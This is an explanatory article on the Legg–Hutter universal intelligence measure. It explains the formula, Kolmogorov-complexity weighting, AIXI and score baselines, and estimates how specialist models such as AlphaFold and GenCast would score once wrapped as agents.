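# How the Legg–Hutter intelligence measure scores superhuman specialist AI systems

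## What does the Legg–Hutter measure compute?

The Legg–Hutter measure, or universal intelligence, is a mathematical definition of machine intelligence that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It gives each system a single score by adding up its performance on every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but researchers still use the definition as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, draws on the definition to explain what it means by human-level AI and superintelligence.

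AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better than any human at that task and does nothing else. Genewein and colleagues describe it as superhuman in a single domain, and for that reason they do not count it as a superintelligence. On the Legg–Hutter measure, it may well score lower than a trivial learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and excels at nothing. Legg and Hutter made this argument about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Whether it also holds for scientific models such as AlphaFold, and whether that would be a fault in the models or in the measure, depends on what the formula adds up.

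### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter based their formula on a one-sentence definition that they condensed from about seventy informal ones by psychologists and AI researchers: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this general approach, which ties intelligence to success in an environment, among the closest to a consensus in the field.

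To make the sentence precise, Legg and Hutter borrowed a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. An agent (π) is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Nothing else about the agent matters, so it can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons. An environment (μ) is a rule that takes the history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

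The reward defines the goal. A tester cannot assume that an arbitrary machine understands language, so the tester has to show what is wanted through rewards, as a trainer does with a dog. Each environment therefore includes a standard of success as well as a world, and chess with a reward for winning is a different environment from chess with a reward for losing.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the winnings, either $1 or nothing, are the reward. With fair coins, the chance of exactly one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each, so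 the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are biased, a different guess may be better, and a good agent would learn this from past tosses and switch.

As it stands, the game can pay a dollar a round forever, and an unlimited total can't serve as a score. The standard remedy is discounting, which shrinks rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. Legg and Hutter decided against this because a fixed factor builds in a planning horizon. With a factor of 0.95 per step, the agent has no reason to look more than about 20 steps ahead, and for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. They instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value V(π, μ) is then the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.

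The Two Coins Game qualifies if its rewards halve each round. A correct guess then earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, so a player who is always right earns a total of 1. An agent that always guesses 1 has a value of 1/2. Guessing at random gives 1/3, and always guessing 0 gives 1/4. No agent can expect more than 1/2, because the coins are fair.

When rewards arrive can matter as much as the agent's skill. Suppose an agent has to guess how many of two coins will land heads, and each coin lands heads nine times in ten. The agent guesses 1 for ten rounds, works out the bias, and guesses 2 from then on. If the reward for a correct guess halves every round, nearly all the available reward comes before the agent switches, and its value is 0.18. If each correct guess earns a thousandth of a point over 1,000 rounds, the same agent has a value of 0.80. *An Approximation of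 the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) observes that the measure includes every computable way of distributing a bounded reward. Both versions of the game are therefore included in the sum as separate environments.

### Program length and the reference machine

The "wide range of environments" includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. Outcomes may be random, as with coin flips. Infinitely many environments meet these conditions, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter set the weights by Kolmogorov complexity.

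The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop can print it. A typical irregular string of the same length has a K of about a trillion, because no program for it is much shorter than the string. For environments, K is in effect the length of the shortest program that specifies how the environment behaves. (Strictly, Legg and Hutter number all computable environments and take the complexity of an environment's number.) The Two Coins Game has a low K because it needs only a few rules, while chess against a competent opponent needs many more and has a higher K.

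A program's length is defined only relative to the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. Formally, this is a universal Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a general-purpose computer, but it can be thought of as a programming language. Legg and Veness compare a machine that resembles Lisp, a language organised around lists, on which environments with a list structure have short programs, with one that resembles Prolog, on which environments with logical rules do. For their experiments they used BF, a minimal language whose standard form has eight symbols.

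*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains that moving from one machine to another changes K by at most a constant, whatever the object, which gives partial protection against arbitrary results. The bound holds because the new machine can always run a translator for programs written for the old one, and the constant is the translator's length. But a constant number of bits in K becomes a constant factor in the weights. A translator of only 10 bits allows a weight to change about a thousandfold, so the choice of machine can alter which of two agents scores higher.

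The measure also requires that no program be the beginning of another program. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) describes a simple way to ensure this, which is to close every program with an END command that appears nowhere else. Computer scientists call such programs prefix-free, and the condition keeps their total weight finite. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) has a short proof that treats each program as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The program 101 covers all fractions that start 0.101, a stretch of length 1/8, and a program of n bits covers a stretch of length 2^(-n). Since no program begins another, the stretches never overlap, so their total length is at most 1. If every string of bits could be a program, the strings of each length would have a combined weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

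### The formula

With these parts in place, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(-K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that keep their total reward within 1. The value V(π, μ) stands for the agent's success. The goal has no symbol of its own, since it sits inside the environment. The factor 2^(-K(μ)) is the weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. One way to picture the weight is to write programs by tossing a coin for every bit: the chance of hitting on one particular program of n bits is 2^(-n). An agent's Υ is then roughly the reward it could expect in an environment whose program came from coin tosses.

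Legg and Hutter justify the simplicity weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They argue that an agent in an unknown environment has to rely on this principle, so a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents that do. The weight halves with each additional bit of program length because each bit has two possible states.

An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, not on how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its description is long, so its weight is tiny, yet every agent succeeds in it. An environment with a short description can also be very hard, such as one where the agent must factor a large number.

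A toy calculation with invented figures illustrates the weights. Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 5, 10 and 20 bits, and an agent did fairly well in the first two and very well in the third.

| Complexity | Weight | Agent's value | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 | 0.01875 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.5 | 0.00049 |
| 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0.9 | 0.00000086 |

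The total is about 0.0192, and 97 percent of it comes from the 5-bit environment. The agent performs best in the 20-bit environment, which contributes only about one part in 22,000. Fifteen extra bits divide a weight by 32,768, so going from complete failure to perfection in the 20-bit environment adds about as much to the total as an improvement of 0.00003 in the 5-bit one. Even 20 bits is very little, less than three characters of ordinary text.

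### The maximum, and why nobody can compute a score

No algorithm can compute K in general, so none can compute Υ. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. As Hutter notes, a computer can still approach K from above. A long search keeps finding shorter programs, but it cannot confirm that the latest is the shortest. Legg and Veness therefore estimated scores by sampling. They generated random programs, discarded those that exceeded a time limit, let the agent interact with the rest and averaged its rewards. The sampling itself weighted the programs, because it produced long ones less often.

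The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI assumes it could be in any computable environment and gives each one an initial probability of 2^(-K). As observations and rewards arrive, it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. It then picks the action with the highest expected total future reward across the environments it hasn't ruled out. AIXI achieves the highest score on a given reference machine because its initial probabilities are the same as the weights in Υ.

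AIXI outperforms other agents on average, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI has to learn from experience which environment it is in, while an agent built for that environment does not.

AIXI also cannot run on any real computer. Leike (2016) showed in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that even a computation that runs forever and keeps correcting its answers is not guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices, although it can settle on choices that are as close to optimal as one likes. However, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, at least when rewards in the distant future count for little. The proof uses a lookup table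 that stores what AIXI would do in its first k steps. Such a table exists for every k, but nobody has a general procedure for filling it in.

### Reading a score against a baseline

Every agent's Υ score lies strictly between 0 and 1, even if the agent is useless or perfect. Leike and Hutter note that the computable environments include a "heaven" that gives full reward whatever the agent does and a "hell" that never gives any. Both have some weight, so heaven raises every agent's score above 0 and hell keeps it below 1.

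These unearned points can be large compared with the earned ones. If the shortest program for heaven had 6 bits, every agent would get 1/64 whatever it did, which is about 16,000 times the entire weight of a 20-bit environment.

A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of an agent that has no skill. The usual choice is an agent that picks its actions at random, which Legg and Hutter place at the bottom of the scale, leaving aside agents that try to do badly. If a random agent in the toy example had values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, it would score about 0.0158, and the first agent's 0.0192 would be only 0.0034 above chance. The 20-bit skill makes up about one part in 4,000 of that margin, which is still very small but larger than its share of the raw score.

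Some researchers have built the baseline into the measure. Legg and Veness allow negative rewards and add a bit to the front of each program that determines whether to reverse the sign of the rewards. Every environment then has a mirror image with the same weight and opposite rewards. A random agent's gains in one cancel its losses in the other, so it scores 0. Alexander and Hutter (2021) proved a more general result in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. If rewards range from -1 to 1 and the reference machine gives each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, every agent whose actions do not depend on its rewards scores exactly 0. This includes both an agent that repeats a single action forever and a more elaborate agent that ignores its rewards. Under the original formula, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no mirror images, such an agent scores above 0 if it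 earns any reward.

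## How can a protein or weather model be scored as an agent?

Legg and Hutter define an agent as something that returns an action for every possible history of observations and rewards. AlphaFold returns a set of coordinates for a protein and then stops. It receives no reward, and its design doesn't determine what it would do in a coin game or a maze. Its universal intelligence score is therefore undefined until someone specifies how it would act in every environment, and the score depends partly on that specification.

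### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 standard kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. The program first searches large databases for related sequences and aligns them with the protein's own. It also takes the known structures of a few related proteins, where available. A neural network with about 93 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) then uses these inputs to compute the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimate how accurate each part of the prediction is.

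AlphaFold's main result comes from the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test held every two years. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet released. Entrants receive only the sequences and have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Most targets are harder to predict than a structure picked at random from the public archive. On 87 protein domains, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method. These errors exclude the worst-fitting 5 percent of positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper's team then tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms.

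AlphaFold 3 extends the task to complexes in which proteins bind DNA, RNA, ions or small molecules such as drugs. It takes the sequences and a line of text describing each small molecule, and predicts their joint structure. Open reproductions of the design have about 370 million parameters. The network uses diffusion, starting from random atom positions and removing the noise step by step, so different random seeds can give different answers.

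*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of AlphaFold 3 on 428 protein structures with a small molecule attached. The test used a separate copy of the model, trained on older data so that it had seen none of these structures. A prediction succeeded if it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 succeeded far more often than Vina, a classical program for this task, even though Vina was given information from the solved structure that would not be available in real use.

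The strongest known successor is IsoDDE, a drug-design system that Isomorphic Labs (2026), a spin-off of Google DeepMind, announced in February. It more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the test structures least like the training data. It also predicts how tightly a molecule binds, in some cases better than physics-based methods that start from an experimental structure. The company has kept the design secret. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but said that outsiders know nothing of the details.

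### GenCast

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presents GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. Its input is the state of the atmosphere now and 12 hours ago. Each state covers 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, on a grid of about a million points, or about 87 million numbers in total. The network has about 57 million parameters and predicts the state 12 hours later. To reach day 15, it runs 29 more times, using its own predictions as input. Because GenCast uses diffusion, repeated runs give a range of forecasts, and a wide range indicates uncertain weather.

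Price's team trained GenCast on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. They compared it with ENS, the main ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a physics simulation 50 times from slightly different starting points. GenCast's forecasts were better on 97.2 percent of 1,320 combinations of quantity, height and lead time. Google released a faster successor, WeatherNext 2, in November 2025.

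### What "superhuman" means here

Neither headline test compared a model with unaided people. Protein predictions are scored against experimental results, so a model cannot beat the experiment and can at best agree with it as well as a second experiment would. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 round of CASP, found in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that AlphaFold 2 often came that close. "Superhuman" here means that the program gets near the experimental answer in minutes or hours, which no earlier prediction method could do.

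Even within its domain, AlphaFold 3 did worse on a set of RNA structures than an entry that had help from human experts. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. But when Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026, Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that several related problems remained open. For example, many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes.

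For GenCast, "superhuman" means a lower forecast error than the best conventional system, which is a physics simulation. GenCast was trained and scored against a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model's output, so it learned in part from the kind of model it outperformed.

In the formula for Υ, an agent's value in an environment is the reward it earns there, with no comparison to a human baseline. A lead over rivals therefore raises an agent's score only if the environment rewards it. Suppose an environment gives full reward for a backbone error below 2 ångströms and none otherwise. AlphaFold 2's median error in CASP would earn full reward, while the runner-up's would earn none. If the threshold were 4 ångströms, both would earn full reward and AlphaFold 2's lead would add nothing to its score.

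### The wrapper

To turn one of these models into an agent, someone has to write a wrapper, a small program that connects the model to the stream of observations and actions. Legg and Hutter require observations and actions to come from finite sets of symbols, and their examples use very small sets, such as left, right, up and down. The wrapper therefore has to translate between the model's data and these symbols, with a protein structure or a weather map encoded as a sequence of symbols.

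Suppose the alphabet has 256 symbols, one for each value of a byte. A protein of 384 amino acids then takes 384 observations, plus markers for the start and end. Its structure has about 3,000 heavy atoms with three coordinates each, so at two symbols per coordinate, the answer takes about 18,000 actions. GenCast's input would take about 350 million observations, and a single 15-day forecast about 5 billion actions. Reserving one symbol for every possible protein of 384 amino acids would avoid splitting the protein across observations, but the alphabet would need about 10^500 symbols, and the agent would have to use the same alphabet even in a coin game.

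Once the encoding exists, the wrapper applies a fixed set of rules to the history:

1. If a query has started but not finished, send an idle symbol and wait.
2. If a query has just finished, decode it, run the model and encode the result.
3. If part of an answer is still unsent, send its next symbol.
4. In every other case, follow the default behaviour.

These rules give an action for every history, so the wrapped model is an agent. AlphaFold 3 and GenCast still qualify despite their random element, because an agent may assign probabilities to its actions. The measure counts rounds of interaction rather than computing time, so the wrapper can search AlphaFold's databases, which contain billions of sequences, between one symbol and the next.

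The encoding determines which environments the model can earn reward in. An environment may reward accurate protein structures but supply the sequence backwards or require the coordinates in another order. The wrapped AlphaFold would then earn little or nothing, even though it has the knowledge of proteins that the task requires. A wrapper could try several formats and keep the one that earns reward, but it would then be learning from reward itself, and some of the resulting score would belong to the wrapper rather than to AlphaFold.

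The simple wrapper ignores reward, so it answers a protein query the same way whether the environment rewards accuracy or error. Under the original formula, this lowers its score little, since it can still collect reward wherever accuracy is rewarded. In the version with mirror-image environments, however, Alexander and Hutter's theorem implies that the wrapped model scores exactly 0, no matter how good its predictions are. To score above 0, the wrapper would at least have to detect that its answers are losing points and stop giving them.

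### What the agent does the rest of the time

Legg and Hutter take Deep Blue's value outside chess to be low because it only plays chess, but they do not specify what it does there. A full calculation needs a rule for how a system behaves outside its specialty. The obvious candidates are to repeat one action forever, to pick actions at random, or to run the model on whatever input arrives.

The first two are easy to compare in small environments. The table shows the share of the available reward that each would earn on average with only two actions. The third row is close to an environment that Legg and Hutter describe, in which an agent earns reward each time it switches between up and down.

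| What the environment rewards | Constant action | Random action |
|---|---|---|
| One particular action | 1 or 0 | 1/2 |
| Repeating the previous action | 1 | 1/2 |
| Changing from the previous action | 0 | 1/2 |
| Guessing a fair coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A constant action scores very well or very badly, and a random one always scores in the middle. The two defaults tie if the environments in the first row come in equal numbers for each action and the second and third rows have equal weight. But the actual weights may not balance. For example, a reference machine favours an agent that always outputs 0 if rewarding the symbol 0 takes fewer bits than rewarding the symbol 1.

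Running the model on everything is the simplest rule to state, since the wrapper no longer has to recognise queries. It is also easy to carry out for AlphaFold, because almost any string of the 20 amino-acid letters is valid input, whether or not the protein exists in nature. The word INTELLIGENCE, for example, spells a chain of 12 amino acids. If the wrapper assigns one of these letters to every symbol it might receive, a few rounds of any game will produce a sequence that AlphaFold can take as input.

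GenCast needs two complete weather states before it can run. If the Two Coins Game sends one symbol per round, an agent that uses GenCast would wait about 350 million rounds for its first complete input. In the version of the game where the reward halves each round, less than a millionth of the total reward is left after 20 rounds. The agent's value in that version would therefore depend almost entirely on what it does while waiting.

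Published evidence suggests that these models still return output in the usual format when the input is strange. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences, and a string from a coin game would normally have none. Some stretches of real proteins have no fixed shape, and Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts plausible but false structure for them. They reduced the problem by adding to the training data AlphaFold 2-style predictions, which show such stretches as long loose loops. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain molecules bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

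AlphaFold usually gives its invented regions very low confidence, so a wrapper could use the confidence score to decide when to switch to the default. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between AlphaFold 2's confidence and its true accuracy over 10,795 protein chains. Those chains all came from real proteins, so the correlation may not hold for coin tosses encoded as amino acid sequences.

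The evidence is mixed on how well weather models handle conditions unlike their training data. Sun and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) removed the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, another neural weather model. The retrained model could not forecast storms of the highest category and underestimated their strength. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there because it had learned from storms in the others. Hakim and Masanam (*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, 2024) gave Huawei's Pangu-Weather artificial starting conditions, including an added source of heat in the tropics, and the simulated atmosphere responded in a physically realistic way. These inputs were unusual but still looked like weather, whereas an array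 filled with the results of a game would be much further from the training data.

Outside its domain, a model that runs on any input sends the environment symbols that encode an imaginary protein or storm. These symbols depend on the input in a complicated way but are unrelated to what the environment rewards. There is no reason to expect them to do better overall than a random or constant action, although they could do well in a few environments by luck.

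This suggests that a fair default for the specialist is the one used by the unskilled agent that serves as its baseline. If both act at random except when a protein query arrives, they behave identically in every environment that never sends one. Those environments cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference comes only from environments that send protein queries. With any other default, part of the difference would come from how well the wrapper happened to do in simple games.

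### The trained network or the training algorithm

The wrapped AlphaFold has already been trained on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, and its parameters stay fixed however many rounds it plays. AIXI, the agent with the maximum score, starts with no data and learns inside each environment. Genewein and colleagues argue that this difference makes a direct comparison misleading. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a network architecture together with the algorithm that trains it, scored on total performance over a lifetime of learning. To compare a trained model with AIXI, one should first give AIXI the same training data. Genewein and colleagues were discussing language models, but their argument applies equally to AlphaFold.

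An environment could send one protein after another and give most of its reward for the first few answers. AlphaFold can earn that reward immediately. AIXI starts with no data on proteins or on which answers earn reward, so it will probably earn less, even though it has the highest possible Υ overall. AlphaFold has the advantage because it was trained beforehand on the roughly 100,000 unique proteins whose structures scientists had determined.

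Giving AIXI the same data means starting its history with the archive. It would then expect more proteins and could predict their shapes from patterns in the archive. It would lose little of its ability elsewhere, because adding a coin game to a program that prints the archive lengthens it by at most roughly the length of the coin game's program. Simple games therefore keep much of their advantage over complicated ones, and AIXI would learn from a few tosses that the proteins had stopped. A specialised algorithm may still outperform AIXI on a narrow set of tests, but Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI, given all the training data, is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the tests become broader.

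Υ can be applied to a frozen network because it depends only on an agent's behaviour. The training algorithm also maps histories to actions if it starts each environment with untrained parameters and updates them as data come in, so it counts as a separate agent with its own score. The name "AlphaFold" can refer to either the frozen network or the training algorithm.

Scoring the training algorithm requires some changes to it. AlphaFold learns by comparing its predicted atom positions with the true ones, but a Legg–Hutter environment is only required to supply a reward. If the environment shows the true structure after each answer, as the Two Coins Game shows the coins, the original method still works. If it sends only a reward, the agent has no true structure to compare its prediction with and needs to learn by some form of trial and error.

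GenCast's training carries over more easily, because the model learns to predict the next state from earlier ones and any environment supplies a next observation. A retrained GenCast would still need a planner to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe AIXI as a predictor combined with planning.

Retraining can raise or lower a system's value. In the game with two coins that each land heads nine times in ten, with the reward spread evenly over 1,000 rounds, a frozen AlphaFold has a value of 0.01 if it always guesses 0, 0.18 if it always guesses 1, and 0.81 if it always guesses 2. A retrained network that guesses 1 for the first 100 rounds, learns the bias, and guesses 2 from then on has a value of about 0.75. It would do about as well if the coins were biased towards tails.

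In a protein environment, the frozen network has an advantage over a network that starts from scratch. Let v be the value the frozen network achieves there, and suppose that the other network receives no reward until it has processed 100,000 structures.

| Agent | Biased coins | Proteins, reward halves with each answer | Proteins, reward even over a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AlphaFold, constant default | 0.01, 0.18 or 0.81 | v | v |
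| AlphaFold's training algorithm, with a way to choose actions | about 0.75 | almost 0 | 0.9v |

The figures for the training algorithm are based on invented learning speeds. AlphaFold's architecture has protein-chain geometry built in, which could make it slow to learn a coin game. A network without that geometry might learn the game faster but protein structures more slowly.

Retraining also makes the system a different kind of agent. A retrained system that can find the bias in a pair of coins has useful behaviour outside its domain, so it is no longer a specialist. The AlphaFold that biologists use, and that produced the CASP results, is the frozen network.

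## How much credit does superhuman skill in one domain earn?

Once someone has chosen a wrapper and a default behaviour, the frozen AlphaFold or GenCast has a definite universal intelligence score. The score splits into three parts:

Υ(specialist) = default score + accidental part + gain from skill

The default score is what the agent would earn if it always followed its default behaviour and never ran the model. The accidental part is how much the model raises or lowers the score in environments where it runs on meaningless input. The gain from skill is the difference the model makes to the score in domain environments, which send genuine queries and reward accurate answers.

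The gain from skill has a simple upper limit. In a domain environment μ, the model adds

2^(-K(μ)) · [V(specialist, μ) − V(default, μ)]

to the score. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket can never exceed 1. Replacing it with 1 in every domain environment gives

gain from skill ≤ Σ 2^(-K(μ))

where the sum runs over the domain environments only. This sum is the domain weight. It does not depend on how accurate the model is, so a perfect predictor of protein structures would have the same ceiling as AlphaFold. Legg and Hutter reasoned along these lines when they called the weight of chess small in the case of Deep Blue, but they gave no figure.

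The accidental part is probably much larger than the gain from skill. Suppose the wrapper treats a certain run of three symbols as the start of a protein query. If an environment sends random symbols from an alphabet of 256, the chance that this run begins at any given point is about one in 17 million. If the environment has a weight of one in a million and gives nearly all its reward in the first 20 rounds, the accident can change the agent's score by up to about 10^(-12). The estimates below put the gain from skill dozens of orders of magnitude lower. A longer marker would make accidents rarer, but every domain environment would have to send it too. Unless the marker follows a simple pattern, this lowers the domain weight by about the same factor.

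The symmetry that Alexander and Hutter describe cancels these accidents exactly on a reference machine with mirror-image environments. The accidents don't have to cancel under the original formula, so whether the wrapped AlphaFold scores above or below an agent with the same default and no knowledge of proteins may depend on luck.

### Protein environments

A domain's weight depends on how short the programs for its environments can be. A program of n bits has a weight of 2^(-n), or about 10^(-0.301n), so a program of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) has a weight of about 10^(-301).

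A protein environment has to send the agent a sequence, obtain the correct shape, read the agent's answer and give a reward if the answer is close enough. It could calculate the correct shape from physical law. The program would contain the equations for electrons and atomic nuclei, the properties of five chemical elements and the make-up of the 20 amino acids, and it would search for the most stable shape in water.

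We can only guess how long such a program would be, but a short program can produce a great deal of structure. In *Surprises in Logic* (2016), the mathematician John Baez describes an animated video of an alien planet made by a program of less than 4 kilobytes, though with help from the computer's operating system and graphics drivers. If the physics program took 4 kilobytes, or 32,000 bits, its weight would be about 10^(-9,633).

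The program also needs suitable proteins. Most random chains of amino acids have no stable shape, and AlphaFold relies on related sequences from nature. Specifying one natural protein of 384 amino acids takes about 1,660 bits, at 4.3 bits per amino acid, which divides the weight by another 10^500. The environment could avoid specifying the protein by simulating evolution. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that an organism from a simulated evolution is no more complex than the program that ran the simulation, even after a trillion years. But the simulation would produce its own proteins, which would have no relatives in AlphaFold's databases.

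An environment can also replay experimental results instead of simulating the physics. The Protein Data Bank held 246,905 structures on 1 January 2026, in a snapshot of 1,583 gigabytes, according to RCSB PDB (2026), the American organisation that helps to run it. That is about 13 trillion bits, which would give the environment a weight of 10^(-3.8 trillion). This weight is too low, because the snapshot includes experimental data and gives the coordinates in three file formats. To grade a backbone to within about 2 ångströms, the program needs only the sequence and a rough trace of the chain. If the trace takes 5 bits per amino acid and the average protein has 384 of them, the sequences and traces for the whole archive come to about 900 million bits.

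However, an environment can put all its reward on a single query. By the same estimate, one protein of 60 amino acids takes about 560 bits. If the rest of the program took about 1,400 bits, the total would be roughly 2,000 bits and the weight about 10^(-602). This environment tests AlphaFold on only one protein, but its weight is about 10^9,000 times that of the physics program.

A different kind of environment rewards agreement with AlphaFold's own output. AlphaFold would earn full reward there even when its predictions were wrong, while a laboratory that measured the true structures would earn less. Every computable agent has an environment like this, whether or not it is good at anything. The program for AlphaFold 2's environment would contain the system's 93 million parameters, which take up about 3 billion bits at 32 bits each, so the environment would have a weight of about 10^(-900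 million). The program for an untrained copy could generate the parameters with a short random-number routine instead of listing them, so agreement with the untrained copy would have far more weight than agreement with the trained one.

### Weather environments

GenCast's input is so large that a weather environment can be short only if it simulates the atmosphere. According to SPEC's *635.weather*, the description of a benchmark for high-performance computers, Matthew Norman's program miniWeather imitates the basic motion of dry air in about 500 lines of code, about 200 of them essential. At 40 characters per line and 2 bits per character after compression, 200 lines come to 16,000 bits, for a weight of about 10^(-4,816). If the simulated air starts at rest, a heat source is enough to set it in motion, so the program needs no weather data.

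GenCast might forecast such an atmosphere badly, because it learned from a rotating planet with moisture, mountains and coastlines. A program that included all of these would be longer, and at ten times the length, the weight would be about 10^(-48,165).

The environment could instead start from a real state of the atmosphere and simulate the physics from there. For GenCast, a single state contains about 87 million numbers. GenCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and *PointZip* (Li, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compresses ERA5's main variables 69-fold, to about half a bit per number. At that rate, one state takes about 40 million bits, and the simulation can generate the second state that GenCast needs.

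The compression method reduces 40 years of the main variables from 275 terabytes to 4, while keeping the error at each point within the data's own uncertainty. It raised a neural weather model's forecast error by less than 1 percent. An environment that replayed the compressed record would need about 32 trillion bits, so its weight would be about 10^(-9.6 trillion).

Other methods compress further. *Can Deep Neural Networks Improve Compression of Very Large Scientific Data?* (Alhumaidi and Skiadopoulos, 2026) reports that CRA5, a neural compressor that sets no limit on individual errors, reduces 226 terabytes of ERA5 to about 0.7 terabytes. A good forecasting model might also shorten the record, since the program would only have to store the model's errors. The paper tests this idea with CRA5 and two forecasting models, including GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model that beats the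 European weather centre's high-resolution forecast on about 90 percent of targets.

When neural models' forecasts were used to compress about 500 days of data, some highly predictable variables shrank up to 9.6 times as much as they did with a conventional compressor, which estimates each point from its neighbours. The dataset as a whole shrank no more than it did with the conventional compressor. The neural models made smaller errors, but those errors had less spatial pattern for the last stage of compression to exploit. This is a limit of one compression method, so a better program might still make more use of the forecasts.

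| Domain environment | Program length in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One protein of 60 amino acids, with its shape stored | 2,000 | 10^(-602) |
| Protein shapes calculated from physical law | 32,000 | 10^(-9,633) |
| Agreement with AlphaFold 2's output | 3 billion | 10^(-900 million) |
| Replay of the full Protein Data Bank snapshot | 13 trillion | 10^(-3.8 trillion) |
| Simulated dry atmosphere, started from rest | 16,000 | 10^(-4,816) |
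| Simulated atmosphere, started from a real state | 40 million | 10^(-12 million) |
| Replay of 40 years of recorded weather | 32 trillion | 10^(-9.6 trillion) |

The lengths below 100,000 bits are based on guesses about how compactly the code could be written, while the others come from file sizes, compression ratios and parameter counts. A reference machine with chemistry or fluid dynamics built in would shorten the simulation programs.

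### Running time

K does not depend on how long a program takes to run, which matters most for the physics program. A protein of 384 amino acids has about 20,000 electrons. If each electron could be in any of 1,000 places, an exact description of their joint state would need 10^60,000 numbers. No physical computer could do this calculation, but the program still counts as simple because its instructions are short. A program that replays the Protein Data Bank would run easily on an ordinary server, but it counts as far more complex.

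Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an extremely long time to run. For a practical test, they suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity, K, with a measure that includes running time, such as Levin's Kt complexity or Schmidhuber's speed prior.

Kt adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, apply this formula to environments. For the running time, they use the expected time for one complete episode with an agent that acts at random, because some environments take longer to compute after certain actions.

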